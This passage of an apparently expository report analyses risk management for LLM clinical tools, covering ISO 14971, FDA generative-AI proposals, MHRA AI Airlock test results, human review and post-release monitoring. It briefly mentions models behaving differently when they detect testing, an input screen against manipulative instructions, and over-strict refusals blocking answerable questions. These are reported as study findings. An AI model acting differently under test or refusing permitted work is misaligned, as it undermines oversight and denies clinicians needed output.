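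These safety standards matter more where device law doesn't apply. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals signed jointly with the UK device regulator, confirms that some tools that only transcribe, summarise and draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The guidance on scribing products still says that summarising with generative AI is likely to make a product a device, so a hospital reading both could be unsure whether its tool is one. The letter also says these tools are expected to start writing discharge summaries.

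The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, they do not adequately address the risks of AI. All 11 focus groups in the review, held in 2025, found important gaps, including in the governance of AI. Participants widely supported stricter requirements for higher-risk products, as with medical device classes.

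### Schemes that replace probability

Several risk schemes avoid estimating probability and use something easier to judge.

In device cybersecurity, the substitute is exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a weakness. An attack that needs physical access to the device and expert skill rates lower than one that anyone could carry out over the internet. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance uses exploitability because past incidents are a poor guide to what attackers will do next. Nagaraja and Bahsi's "likelihood" is also a measure of exploitability. Their lowest level covers attacks that need insider access or rare conditions, and their highest covers trivial attacks and those already seen in the field. Exploitability is a reasonable way to rank attacks when there are no data on them, but an easy attack that benefits nobody may never happen. Exploitability also doesn't apply to ordinary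 omissions, which have no attacker.

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, rates software by how much control it has. Its five categories run from autonomous software, which can cause an accident before anyone can intervene, to software with no effect on safety. The category and the severity of the possible accident together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. The drafter would probably be "influential", the second-lowest category, because it supplies information for a person's decision. Since an error could be fatal, the developer would have to analyse the requirements and architecture and do in-depth safety testing. The categories suit software that commands hardware better than software that writes text. For example, if the hospital stopped requiring a doctor's signature, the drafter could arguably stay in the same category, because it would still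 only supply information to a person, the family doctor.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a matrix for medical software in 2014. One axis is the patient's situation, and the other is what the software's information is for:

| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
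| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The drafter informs clinical management, so it is in category II for critically ill patients and category I for everyone else. A product that covers several situations takes the highest category that applies, so the drafter is in category II overall. This rule is sensible for sorting whole products, but it doesn't help the team decide whether to address missing steroids or missing antibiotics first.

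The military and IMDRF schemes do not require an error rate, so a manufacturer can apply them before it has built anything but cannot use them to tell a good model from a bad one.

### Testing the FDA's two axes against ISO 14971

The FDA's discussion paper sketches a similar matrix for generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, describes a horizontal axis for how much the software does and a vertical axis for the consequences of a wrong output. Lenz lists four levels of activity: non-directive, directing action, taking action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. For example, a risk score for future heart disease is non-directive, while telling a patient to go to an emergency department directs action.

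The drafter is hard to place. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA considers an output more directive the more specific, personal or action-oriented it is, even without words like "should". The drafter's account of the hospital stay gives information, but a list of drugs to continue is an instruction to the family doctor. The list is also read by both the hospital doctor, who can check it against the record, and the family doctor, who usually can't.

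Lenz writes that the two axes mirror ISO 14971, with more autonomy meaning less oversight and so a higher probability of harm. The consequences axis does correspond closely to severity. The activity axis covers only part of probability. In the earlier calculation, P1 is the model's error rate and the doctor's check is part of P2, so removing the doctor raises P2 and leaves P1 unchanged. Three versions of the drafter show the effect, keeping the earlier 5% chance that an uncaught omission causes harm:

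| Version | Drafts with a critical omission | Omissions nobody catches | Patients harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, doctor signs | 1% | 30% | 15 |
| Strong model, doctor signs | 0.01% | 30% | 0.15 |
| Strong model, no review | 0.01% | 100% | 0.5 |

The FDA's matrix would put the first two versions in the same place, although one harms 100 times as many patients as the other. It would rate the unreviewed version riskiest, although the weak model with a doctor's signature harms 30 times as many patients.

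If the hazardous situation started only when the doctor signed, the doctor's check would belong to P1, and autonomy would stand in for part of P1 instead, but the model's error rate would still be missing. Autonomy is also only a rough guide to how well people check, because "under supervision" covers both a doctor who compares every line with the record and one who signs 30 drafts at the end of a shift.

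The matrix can reasonably leave out the error rate if the FDA uses it to decide how much testing a product needs, because nobody knows the error rate before testing. According to Covington, the FDA suggests scaling evidence and monitoring to the device's risk. It would be a mistake for a manufacturer to copy its product's position on the matrix into its ISO 14971 file as a risk estimate, because the file needs the error rate measured in testing.

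### Comments on the FDA's matrix

Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the matrix would require, or how the regions relate to the three US device classes. In its comment of 19 October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence, but does not want them to become a new classification system by default. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because the line between informing and directing isn't obvious and two companies might describe similar products differently.

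The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries, where a small difference in description leads to a large difference in requirements, because companies would design their products around them. The drafter's manufacturer might, for instance, reword "continue apixaban" (an anticoagulant) as "apixaban: taken before admission" to look less directive, which would make the summary worse. The two requests conflict, since objective criteria tend to create such boundaries. One way to reconcile them would be to increase testing gradually with the number of patients who could be seriously harmed.

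Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises several possible refinements that the FDA raised. A chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on, so a rating based on its first answer would be too low. Generalists may be less able than specialists to judge an output, and patients less able than professionals.

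The Chamber opposes treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, but it depends on a professional seeing the output before the patient acts. Without that check, a patient who can't recognise an error is in much the same position as a family doctor who receives an unsigned summary.

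The Chamber also wants the consequences axis to reflect whether there is a human reviewer and how qualified they are. This would count the reviewer twice, because the activity axis already includes supervision. Review mostly makes harm less likely rather than less severe, because a fatal drug omission has the same consequence if the doctor misses it.

Its suggestion about tools that advise patients whether to seek care is more useful. Such a tool can fail to send someone with a heart attack to hospital or send people who are well, and the Chamber wants the criteria to count both errors. A single rating for "wrong output" would hide the trade-off between them, since a developer can reduce missed heart attacks by sending almost everyone to hospital. The risk file should therefore have separate rows for missed emergencies and unnecessary visits, each with its own probability and severity.

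## Verifying that risk controls work

Risks that score 6 or more on the drafter's matrix need controls. ISO 14971 requires considering safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. It also requires checking that each control is in the released product and that it lowers the risk. For a language model, the second check takes more work than the first, because a control can work on one draft and fail on the next.

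### Where LLM controls fall in the order

| Control | Place in the order | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the task, for example by copying the medication list with ordinary software | Safe design | The hospital record is itself wrong |
| Retrieval, where the model answers from passages that software finds in trusted sources | Safe design, in part | The search misses a passage, or the model misreads it |
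| Training the model to refuse certain requests | Safe design in form | A reworded request gets through, or the model refuses a proper one |
| Output filter, a program that blocks or flags certain text | Protective measure | The error falls outside the filter's rules |
| Second model that checks the draft | Protective measure | Both models have the same blind spot |
| Human review | Depends on the software | The reader trusts a fluent draft |
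| Warnings | Information for users | People stop reading them |

Retrieval is hard to classify as a risk control. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) helped test a product that uses it, and the agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes it as safety by design. That description is fair because retrieval changes how the product arrives at its answers. But the model can still write something false, whereas copying the medication list directly removes the model from that task.

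Human review can fall into either of the two lower-priority types of risk control. If the drafting tool blocks signing until the doctor has confirmed each drug, that step is a protective measure. If the manual tells doctors to read drafts carefully, that instruction is only information for users.

ISO's order ranks kinds of control, and for an LLM it also helps to ask how much each control depends on the model behaving well. A filter written in ordinary code ranks below refusal training in that order, but it fails in predictable ways, like the software that copies the medication list.

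The first check, that the control is in the product, is easy for ordinary code. It is just as easy for an instruction in a prompt, but only the model's output shows whether it follows the instruction. For example, NHS England is developing a real counterpart to the drafter, called Safe Summarisation, whose prompt tells the model not to generate new diagnoses, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which the products' makers wrote. Testers would have to read the tool's output to find out whether the model follows that instruction. Refusal training leaves no line of code to inspect, so the only way to check that it is in the product is to test whether it works.

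### What it costs to show an effect

Suppose 1% of the drafter's summaries leave out something critical, and the team adds a second model in the hope of halving that rate. It produces one group of summaries without the checker and another with it, and doctors count the omissions in each. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't real, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of summaries needed in each group is then

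n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two omission rates and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, n is about 4,700. The two groups would contain roughly 47 and 24 omissions, and doctors would have to read 9,400 summaries to find them. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,350 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

Verifying a risk control by counting errors takes far more summaries when the errors are rare. Showing that a control halves an error rate of 4% takes about 1,100 summaries in each group, while showing that it halves a rate of 0.1% takes about 47,000. The controls on the rarest and most dangerous errors are therefore the hardest to verify this way.

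A checker takes less work to test because it runs on finished drafts. The team can plant omissions in 200 drafts, rather than search for real ones, and count how many the checker catches. If it catches 100, its true catch rate is probably between 43% and 57%. However, planted omissions may be easier to spot than the ones the model makes. This method doesn't work for a new prompt or a retrieval system, because those change what the model writes.

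The team also has to run the checker on sound drafts. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, it will raise about 4,950 false alarms over 100,000 summaries, alongside the 500 real omissions it catches. Doctors who see ten false alarms for every real one will soon start dismissing all the alarms.

### Letting a model do the marking

Using another LLM to score the summaries would remove most of the labour. Philips tried this with software that writes the concluding section of radiology reports. Two radiologists reviewed the scores an LLM judge had given to 70 reports and disagreed with 25% of its accuracy scores and 35% of its completeness scores, according to MHRA. The judge therefore did worst on completeness, which the drafter's team most needs to measure. It also gave higher marks to reports that recommended something, even when the recommendation was inappropriate, such as surgery that a radiologist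 wouldn't normally suggest.

NHS England found a similar weakness. It ran the same notes through its summariser and its LLM judge 500 times, and the completeness scores varied widely. It had not yet calibrated the judge against clinicians.

Its alternative is more promising. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. An LLM answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and a program compares the two answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the summary scores zero on that question. This replaces a vague judgment about completeness with checks on specific facts. It will find a missing anticoagulant only if one of the questions asks about anticoagulants.

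### What the AI Airlock learned

These tests come from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works with manufacturers to try out regulation on real products. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four products, and a second phase with seven ended in March 2026.

The pilot's clearest test of a control involved AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers doctors' questions using retrieval from national guidelines and a drug reference book. Doctors received questions at random and answered them with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which they were using. The team expected fabrication rates of 0% for SmartGuideline and 5% for ChatGPT-4o, so 203 answers per group would have been enough to detect the difference. It collected 436 per group. Fabrications appeared in 23 of the ChatGPT-4o answers (5.3%) and none of the SmartGuideline answers.

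That is good evidence that the design works for questions like these. Zero in 436 still allows a true rate of up to about 0.7%, by the rule for clean tests in the section on probability. The questions also came from the same guidance that SmartGuideline searches, so the test shows little about questions that the guidance doesn't answer. Retrieval doesn't guarantee a clean result. OncoFlow, another pilot product, which matches cancer patients to treatment guidelines, still had a fabrication rate of 3.4%.

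AutoMedica then scored the risks under ISO 14971, multiplying likelihood by severity. ChatGPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9 and SmartGuideline 2 × 1 = 2. The second score is too low because the team gave SmartGuideline's fabrications the lowest severity as well as the lowest likelihood, since it had produced none. A control that makes an error rarer doesn't make it less harmful when it happens. With the same severity as ChatGPT-4o's, SmartGuideline's score for fabrication would be 1 × 3 = 3.

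In the second phase, Tortus tested two controls on its note-writing software. One, called the Shell, compares each passage of a note with the transcript, and removes or revises anything the transcript doesn't support. The other screens any extra text that the doctor types in, to stop instructions that would take the software beyond its purpose. Tortus counted the notes containing at least one unsupported statement that could affect diagnosis, prescribing or other decisions:

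| | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 56% | 39% |
| Input screen only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings, though less well on real consultations. The input screen helped in the simulations but had no statistically significant effect in real use. The testers had inserted awkward or manipulative instructions into every simulated consultation, but real doctors rarely type such instructions. A control can therefore pass a test because the problem it targets is much more common in the test than in real use.

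An LLM judge decided which statements could affect care, so these percentages have the weaknesses described above. The study also measured only unsupported statements. A check of this kind can remove an invented drug but won't detect omissions, such as a missing drug.

### Why a pass may not last

A control that passed its tests can still fail when users word things differently from the test questions. SmartGuideline answered a question about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when the question asked for "referral criteria". *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was about the same whether they received each case all at once or through a normal conversation, but it fell markedly when the simulated patient had a cognitive bias. Testing only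 with neutral, cooperative patients would not have revealed this drop.

The supplier may also replace the model. NHS England simulated this by moving its summariser from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable, apparently because they packed in more information. If the drafter changed in the same way, the model might omit less but a tired doctor might miss more, so the team would need to repeat its tests of human review as well as its tests of the model. Prompts have similar effects. Telling the model it was a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, and telling it that it was an administrative assistant made them easier to read.

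Monitoring may not catch a decline either. NHS England added an unfamiliar disease to its synthetic notes halfway through a four-week period, and none of its measures changed. The summariser could work out roughly what the disease was from the surrounding text, and the judge was also unfamiliar with it. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context.

A model might also behave differently if something in the input, such as an obviously invented patient, suggests that it is being tested. None of the Airlock studies examined this. The best protection is to make the test indistinguishable from real use. Tortus came close by running its controls on real consultations in the background, without storing the data or changing what the doctors saw.

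### Human review

The drafter's earlier risk estimates assumed that doctors miss 30% of critical omissions, and the results depend heavily on that figure.

Strong evidence that doctors follow wrong advice predates these products. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

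*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar effect with LLMs. Forty-six physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an LLM's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The LLM's answers came with citations. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice when no citation appeared to support it, but only 35% when one did. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so some of the gap may come from people finding support for answers they already liked. Even so, the result is a warning for products that rely on citations to make review easier.

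A study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is more reassuring about physicians, whose diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Lay people's accuracy fell by about 21% in the same situation and rose by about 13% when the AI was right. This supports a suggestion in the FDA's discussion paper that products for patients may need stronger controls, as reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

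*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a chatbot collected information before specialist appointments. The researchers checked the specialists' notes for signs of conclusions copied from the chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. But the doctors in the trial wrote their own notes, whereas a doctor using the drafter signs text that the model wrote, which makes it much easier to adopt the model's mistakes.

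In all these experiments, doctors could see the advice and question it. If a draft omits the patient's anticoagulant, the doctor can catch the omission only by remembering the drug or checking the record. Doctors could well miss such omissions more often than these results suggest.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025, that compared doctors who received some wrong LLM recommendations with doctors who received only correct ones. Because both groups had an LLM, this design separates the effect of the errors from the effect of having help. The drafter's team could add a similar comparison group, reviewing sound drafts, to the earlier test in which doctors review drafts with planted omissions. Any on-screen prompt meant to make doctors more careful is also a control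 and needs its own test. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial for this purpose in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

One trial before release can't establish that human review will keep working, because reviewers' behavior changes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control, since people check less carefully once a product has proved reliable. A more reliable model could therefore make human review less effective.

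NHS England tried to track over-reliance through edit depth, the number of changes clinicians make to a draft before accepting it. But edit depth could fall because clinicians have stopped reading closely or because the drafts have improved, and NHS England ran out of time for a proper test. Planting a known error in an occasional draft would show more clearly whether clinicians are reading closely, provided the software stops anyone from sending that draft.

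### Risks that controls create

A risk control can create a new risk, as SmartGuideline's rules against fabrication did. In the first version, they were so strict that the system failed to answer 35 of 413 questions (8.5%) even though the information was available. After changes, this fell to 5 of 436 (1.1%). ChatGPT-4o answered all of the 80 questions it was asked.

AutoMedica gave these failures the lowest severity, reasoning that a tool that gives no answer can't mislead anyone. Participants in a workshop that MHRA held in February 2025 were less sure. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records the argument that missing information can be as harmful as false information, especially when the clinician doesn't know it is missing. AutoMedica's score is defensible for its own product because a blank answer is visible. The same score would be wrong for the drafter, whose omissions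 are hidden inside a finished document.

Fine-tuning, or training a general model further on specialised data, can also change the risks in unexpected ways. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three general models with three medically trained ones, all small by current standards. Each model answered 200 real questions from patients. Three other LLMs then scored the answers from 0 to 5 for how much harm a patient could suffer by acting on them. They scored six kinds of statement, such as dosing instructions, mentions of high-risk drugs, and overconfident claims.

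All six models had similar overall scores, averaging between 1.24 and 1.43. But two of the three medical models scored lower than their general counterparts on high-risk drugs and higher on overconfident claims. The third scored lower on dosing and showed no significant change elsewhere. Doshi also found almost no relation between the risk scores and the rate of factual errors, so a team that checked its fine-tuning only with a test of medical facts could miss these changes.

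The case for "reshapes, not reduces" is weaker than the title suggests. The three judges agreed least on the two categories that moved in opposite directions, scoring 0.19 for high-risk drugs and 0.31 for overconfidence, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When Doshi left out those two categories, one medical model came out slightly safer than the general model it was built on. Another of the three pairs was two unrelated models, so the difference between them may not be due to medical training. The scoring also counts a correct warning against combining a drug with warfarin, an anticoagulant, as a mention of a high-risk drug, so a lower score in that category isn't always safer.

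The study is still a good reason to test each kind of error separately after any change to the model. If the drafter's team fine-tuned its model to reduce omissions, the team would also need to check whether the model had changed "possible pneumonia" in the record to "pneumonia" in the summary.

### The FDA's competency approach

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA says that methods designed for software "with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, DHInsights reports. As an alternative, the FDA outlines a competency assessment modelled on doctors' training, with two stages before a product goes on sale.

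The first is benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs the device on standard, reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and ability to cope with new cases. The second is clinical confirmation. Lenz lists the forms it could take, which would work roughly like this for the drafter:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the drafter summarises last year's records, and doctors compare the results with what happened to the patients.
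- **Shadow deployment:** it drafts summaries for current patients, but nobody uses them.
- **Standardised patients:** trained actors or simulations play patients. This suits a chatbot better than the drafter.
- **Clinician adjudication:** a panel of doctors judges the output.
- **Prospective study:** some wards use the drafter and others don't, and researchers follow the patients.

The second stage matters because exam results are a poor guide to how well a model works in use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) notes that LLMs score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams but may not do as well in real settings. The study therefore tested people and models together, assigning 1,298 members of the public to work through ten medical scenarios with either an LLM or another source of information.

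Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment can show how often the drafter omits a drug on real records, but not how often doctors miss the omission, because no doctor signs the drafts. A manufacturer that claims human review as a control needs a prospective study, or at least a simulation in which doctors review and sign drafts.

Lenz regards the two stages as verification and validation under new names. Lenz expects the difficulty to lie in sample sizes and statistics, on which the FDA has asked for advice. The larger gap is the one Lenz raised about requirements. A medical licensing exam has a pass mark, but the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set one.

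Competency assessment can't fill this gap by itself, because the pass mark depends on how much harm is acceptable. For the medication list, the drafter's team could take the pass mark from its risk file, where a limit of one harmed patient a year meant that fewer than about 0.07% of drafts could contain a critical omission. The regulator's second Airlock report similarly notes that a statistically significant change in performance is often not clinically important, so thresholds need to reflect clinical importance.

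No such figure is available for the account of the hospital stay, and the most workable criterion there is probably a comparison with summaries that doctors write unaided. If both kinds of summary had a true error rate of 1%, showing that the drafter's rate was no more than half a percentage point higher would take about 4,900 summaries of each kind.

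## Accepting residual risk and monitoring it after release

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer decides how much harm is acceptable. It applies its criteria to each residual risk, then judges the residual risks together.

### Acceptance step by step

Suppose the drafter's manufacturer now uses ordinary software to copy the medication list, so missing drugs are rare. The model still sometimes leaves out a specialist's advice, typed in the middle of a long note, that a shadow on the patient's lung needs another scan in three months. The family doctor then doesn't know to arrange the scan. The team estimates that the resulting delays in diagnosing cancer permanently injure two patients a year. On its matrix, this occasional, permanent harm scores 6, so it needs control.

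The team looks for another control. If none is practicable, it can turn to a benefit-risk analysis. The standard defines benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health, and its companion guide does not let manufacturers count business advantages. This makes the drafter harder to justify, because its main advantage is that it saves time. If it saves ten minutes a summary, it would save about 16,700 hours of doctors' work a year. Patients benefit if doctors spend those hours on the wards, but not if the hospital employs fewer doctors, so the manufacturer needs evidence of what hospitals do with the time.

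A product can still fail the overall judgment even if all its individual risks pass. For example, twelve risks that each permanently injure 0.9 patients a year score only 3 each, but a single risk that caused all 10.8 injuries would score 9.

ISO/TS 24971-2 does not treat performance targets as risk criteria. The drafter's team might require the model to keep at least 99% of follow-up recommendations. If 20,000 patients a year each have one, a model that just meets the target misses 200. Missing 200 reminders about routine blood pressure checks would do little harm, but missing 200 recommendations for lung scans could kill people. The team therefore has to find out which recommendations the model misses before it can estimate the risk from a performance figure.

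In the European Union, a company may have to reduce a risk further even if the risk already meets its acceptance criteria. Regulators and manufacturers have disputed this point for years.

### The same risk at 50 million uses

If the drafter harms one patient in every 100,000 uses, it harms one patient a year when it drafts 100,000 summaries a year, and 500 if wider sales raise that to 50 million. Its risk matrix defines each probability band both by the rate of harm per use and by the number of patients harmed a year. At 50 million summaries a year, the harm is still "occasional" by rate but "frequent" by number of patients.

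There is a good argument that scale shouldn't matter. Each patient faces the same risk however many people use the product, and the benefits grow along with the harms, so a benefit-risk analysis that justified the product at small scale should also justify it at large scale.

A control that is impracticable for a small product can become practicable as use grows. Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and halves the risk. It would cost $2 million per injury prevented for a product that causes one injury a year, but only $4,000 for a product that causes 500. ISO 14971 allows the benefit-risk justification only when further risk reduction isn't practicable, so a company that could justify rejecting the control at launch could not justify rejecting it at the larger scale. The standard doesn't automatically reopen the decision when sales grow, but a manufacturer could include this in its own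 plan, for example by repeating the analysis whenever use grows tenfold.

Scale also makes a bad update more dangerous. If an update made harm ten times as likely and the company took two weeks to notice, the small product would probably harm nobody in that time (the expected number is 0.4), while the large one would harm about 190 people.

### Choosing a comparison

Whether a risk looks acceptable also depends on the alternative. For generated text with no single correct answer, an FDA discussion paper suggests two standards of comparison, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

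The median clinician is a weaker standard than it sounds, because half of all clinicians are better. The standard also doesn't specify what the manufacturer should compare. Because a doctor always signs the drafter's summaries, the fair comparison is between those signed summaries and the ones doctors write unaided.

The table uses invented figures for a hospital system with 100,000 discharges a year. As before, 5% of the critical omissions that reach the family doctor cause harm. Doctors writing unaided make a critical omission in 0.8% of summaries. Today 5% of summaries arrive too late to be of use, and 0.5% of the patients affected come to harm.

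| Alternative | Patients harmed a year |
|---|---|
| Doctors write every summary on time | 40 |
| Present practice, including late summaries | 63 |
| The drafter, with a doctor signing | 15 |
| The best rival tool, with a doctor signing | 5 |

The manufacturer would naturally compare the drafter with present practice, which makes the drafter look four times as safe. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether hospitals should have such a tool at all, provided the drafter gets summaries out on time. It is a poor way to judge whether the manufacturer has done enough, because a rival has shown that two thirds of the remaining harm is avoidable. ISO 14971 also supports comparison with the rival, because it requires acceptability criteria to take account of the state of the art.

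Real products may not perform better than unaided doctors. In the Dutch hospital comparison, the LLM's summaries were less complete than the doctors'. A manufacturer whose product had the same shortfall would have to rely on the doctor's review to correct it.

### Benefit when one product does several jobs

Suppose the company adds a function that answers doctors' questions about doses. In a year it helps three patients and harms eight. The summaries prevent 25 harms a year compared with unaided doctors, so the product as a whole still prevents a net 20. A benefit-risk analysis of the whole product would be favorable and would not show that the dose function does more harm than good.

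The remedy is to analyse each function separately whenever the company can switch it off without losing the others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for something similar in its comments to the FDA, although it is criticising the idea of general "competency". It wants manufacturers to test specific tasks and identify where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't, and which mitigations it needs.

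A general chatbot takes every request through one text box, so its functions are harder to separate. ISO's definition of benefit removes part of the problem, because help with recipes and emails doesn't count. For medical uses, the company could ask what users would gain and lose if it blocked a kind of question. If it blocks dose questions, some people will avoid a dangerous answer, and others will get a worse answer from a web search than the chatbot would have given. This comparison is difficult, but it is more informative than weighing all the chatbot's benefits against all its harms.

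### Monitoring under clause 10

Every decision to accept a risk relies on estimates, so clause 10 of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to keep checking those estimates during production and for as long as the device is in use. New hazards, changed risks and better alternatives can be reasons to reopen the analysis, and the manufacturer must also report weaknesses in its own process to top management.

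For most devices, complaints are a useful part of the evidence. People burned by a heating pad will write to the manufacturer. The drafter's omissions produce very few complaints, because a family doctor who never heard about the lung scan doesn't know that anything is missing. The cancer may come to light 18 months later at another hospital, where nobody has any reason to look at an old discharge summary. A manufacturer that waited for complaints would probably conclude that its product was safe, so the drafter's team has to look for errors itself.

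### What a sample can show

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three monitoring methods the FDA is considering. The manufacturer could periodically repeat its premarket tests, clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or the manufacturer could watch for drift, a decline in performance as patients, data or parts of the model change.

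Clinician review is the most direct of these, but it needs a large sample. Suppose reviewers read 1% of the drafter's summaries, which is 1,000 a year, and the error rate is 0.1%. They should expect to find one error a year. If the rate doubles, they should expect two, but the old rate would also produce two or more in about a quarter of years. If the team raised the alarm only at four errors, to avoid reacting to chance, it would have a 14% chance of noticing the doubling in any one year.

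Reviewers would need to read about 10,000 summaries a year to have an 84% chance of noticing, with a false alarm about one year in 20. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours. The chance of noticing depends on the number of summaries read rather than the percentage. At 50 million uses a year, 10,000 summaries is 0.02% of the total, and a large manufacturer could pay reviewers to read that many every month.

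Innolitics reports that the FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. An automated judge could read all 100,000 summaries, and it wouldn't have to be very good at finding errors. If it caught half of them and wrongly flagged one sound draft in 1,000, a doubling of the error rate would raise the number of flags from about 150 to about 200, which would be easy to notice. But if it wrongly flagged one sound draft in 20, flags would rise from about 5,050 to about 5,090, and the increase would not stand out from the usual variation. For monitoring, a low and steady rate of false alarms matters more than a high catch rate.

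### Planned changes and silent ones

Software makers expect to change their products, but in the United States a significant change to a device normally needs a new application to the FDA. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Crowell & Moring advises companies to start on the plan during product design, because it must be submitted with the original application.

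The drafter's plan could cover rewording the prompt and moving to a newer version of the foundation model. Before each change, the manufacturer would repeat its test on 4,500 summaries and its study of how doctors review drafts. It would also keep the old version ready in case the new one did worse. The plan could not cover extending the drafter to children, because that would change the intended use.

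A plan like this assumes that the manufacturer knows when the product has changed. If the drafter uses a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier could change that model without telling anyone. Hall Render notes that suppliers also control when their models refuse requests. A stricter refusal policy designed for consumer chatbots might stop the drafter from summarising a hospital stay that followed an overdose.

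According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering options that range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before each change. Neither helps with a change the manufacturer hasn't noticed. Lenz identifies the same gap in the existing US quality rules, which require new verification after release when the design changes, but not when performance drifts without a design change.

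Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways for manufacturers to detect and respond to updates. A contract can require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. This delays a change of model, but suppliers retire old models, so the manufacturer will have to switch eventually.

The best-known technical control is to run the same test every night. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether this would be enough to detect a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. It could work well if the team picks difficult cases. For example, if the model omits a key fact in 20% of 300 difficult records, the team would see about 60 omissions a night, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 80. If an update raised the rate to 30%, the number would rise to about 90. The team would know by the next morning that something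 had changed, though not how many patients the update would harm. With 300 ordinary records, where omissions are rare, the test might not detect the same update.

### Foundation model master files

The FDA has also proposed that foundation model developers could submit a voluntary, confidential master file, which device manufacturers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the way the FDA handles drug capsules. A capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug company, but the FDA needs to know them.

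According to Innolitics, the FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in health care, guardrails, and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials reports that filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

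Master files would help FDA reviewers more than the drafter's team. The manufacturer has to do the hazard analysis, and under a confidential scheme it could cite the supplier's list of known failures without reading it. Update notices would be more useful, as long as the supplier sends them to the manufacturer as well as the FDA.

Suppliers may also have little reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small market for the largest AI companies, and a written list of known medical failures could be used against them in a lawsuit. Innolitics suggests that openness could become a selling point, but that seems more likely for a small supplier competing for medical customers than for a company whose models are already widely used.

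### Less evidence before release, more after

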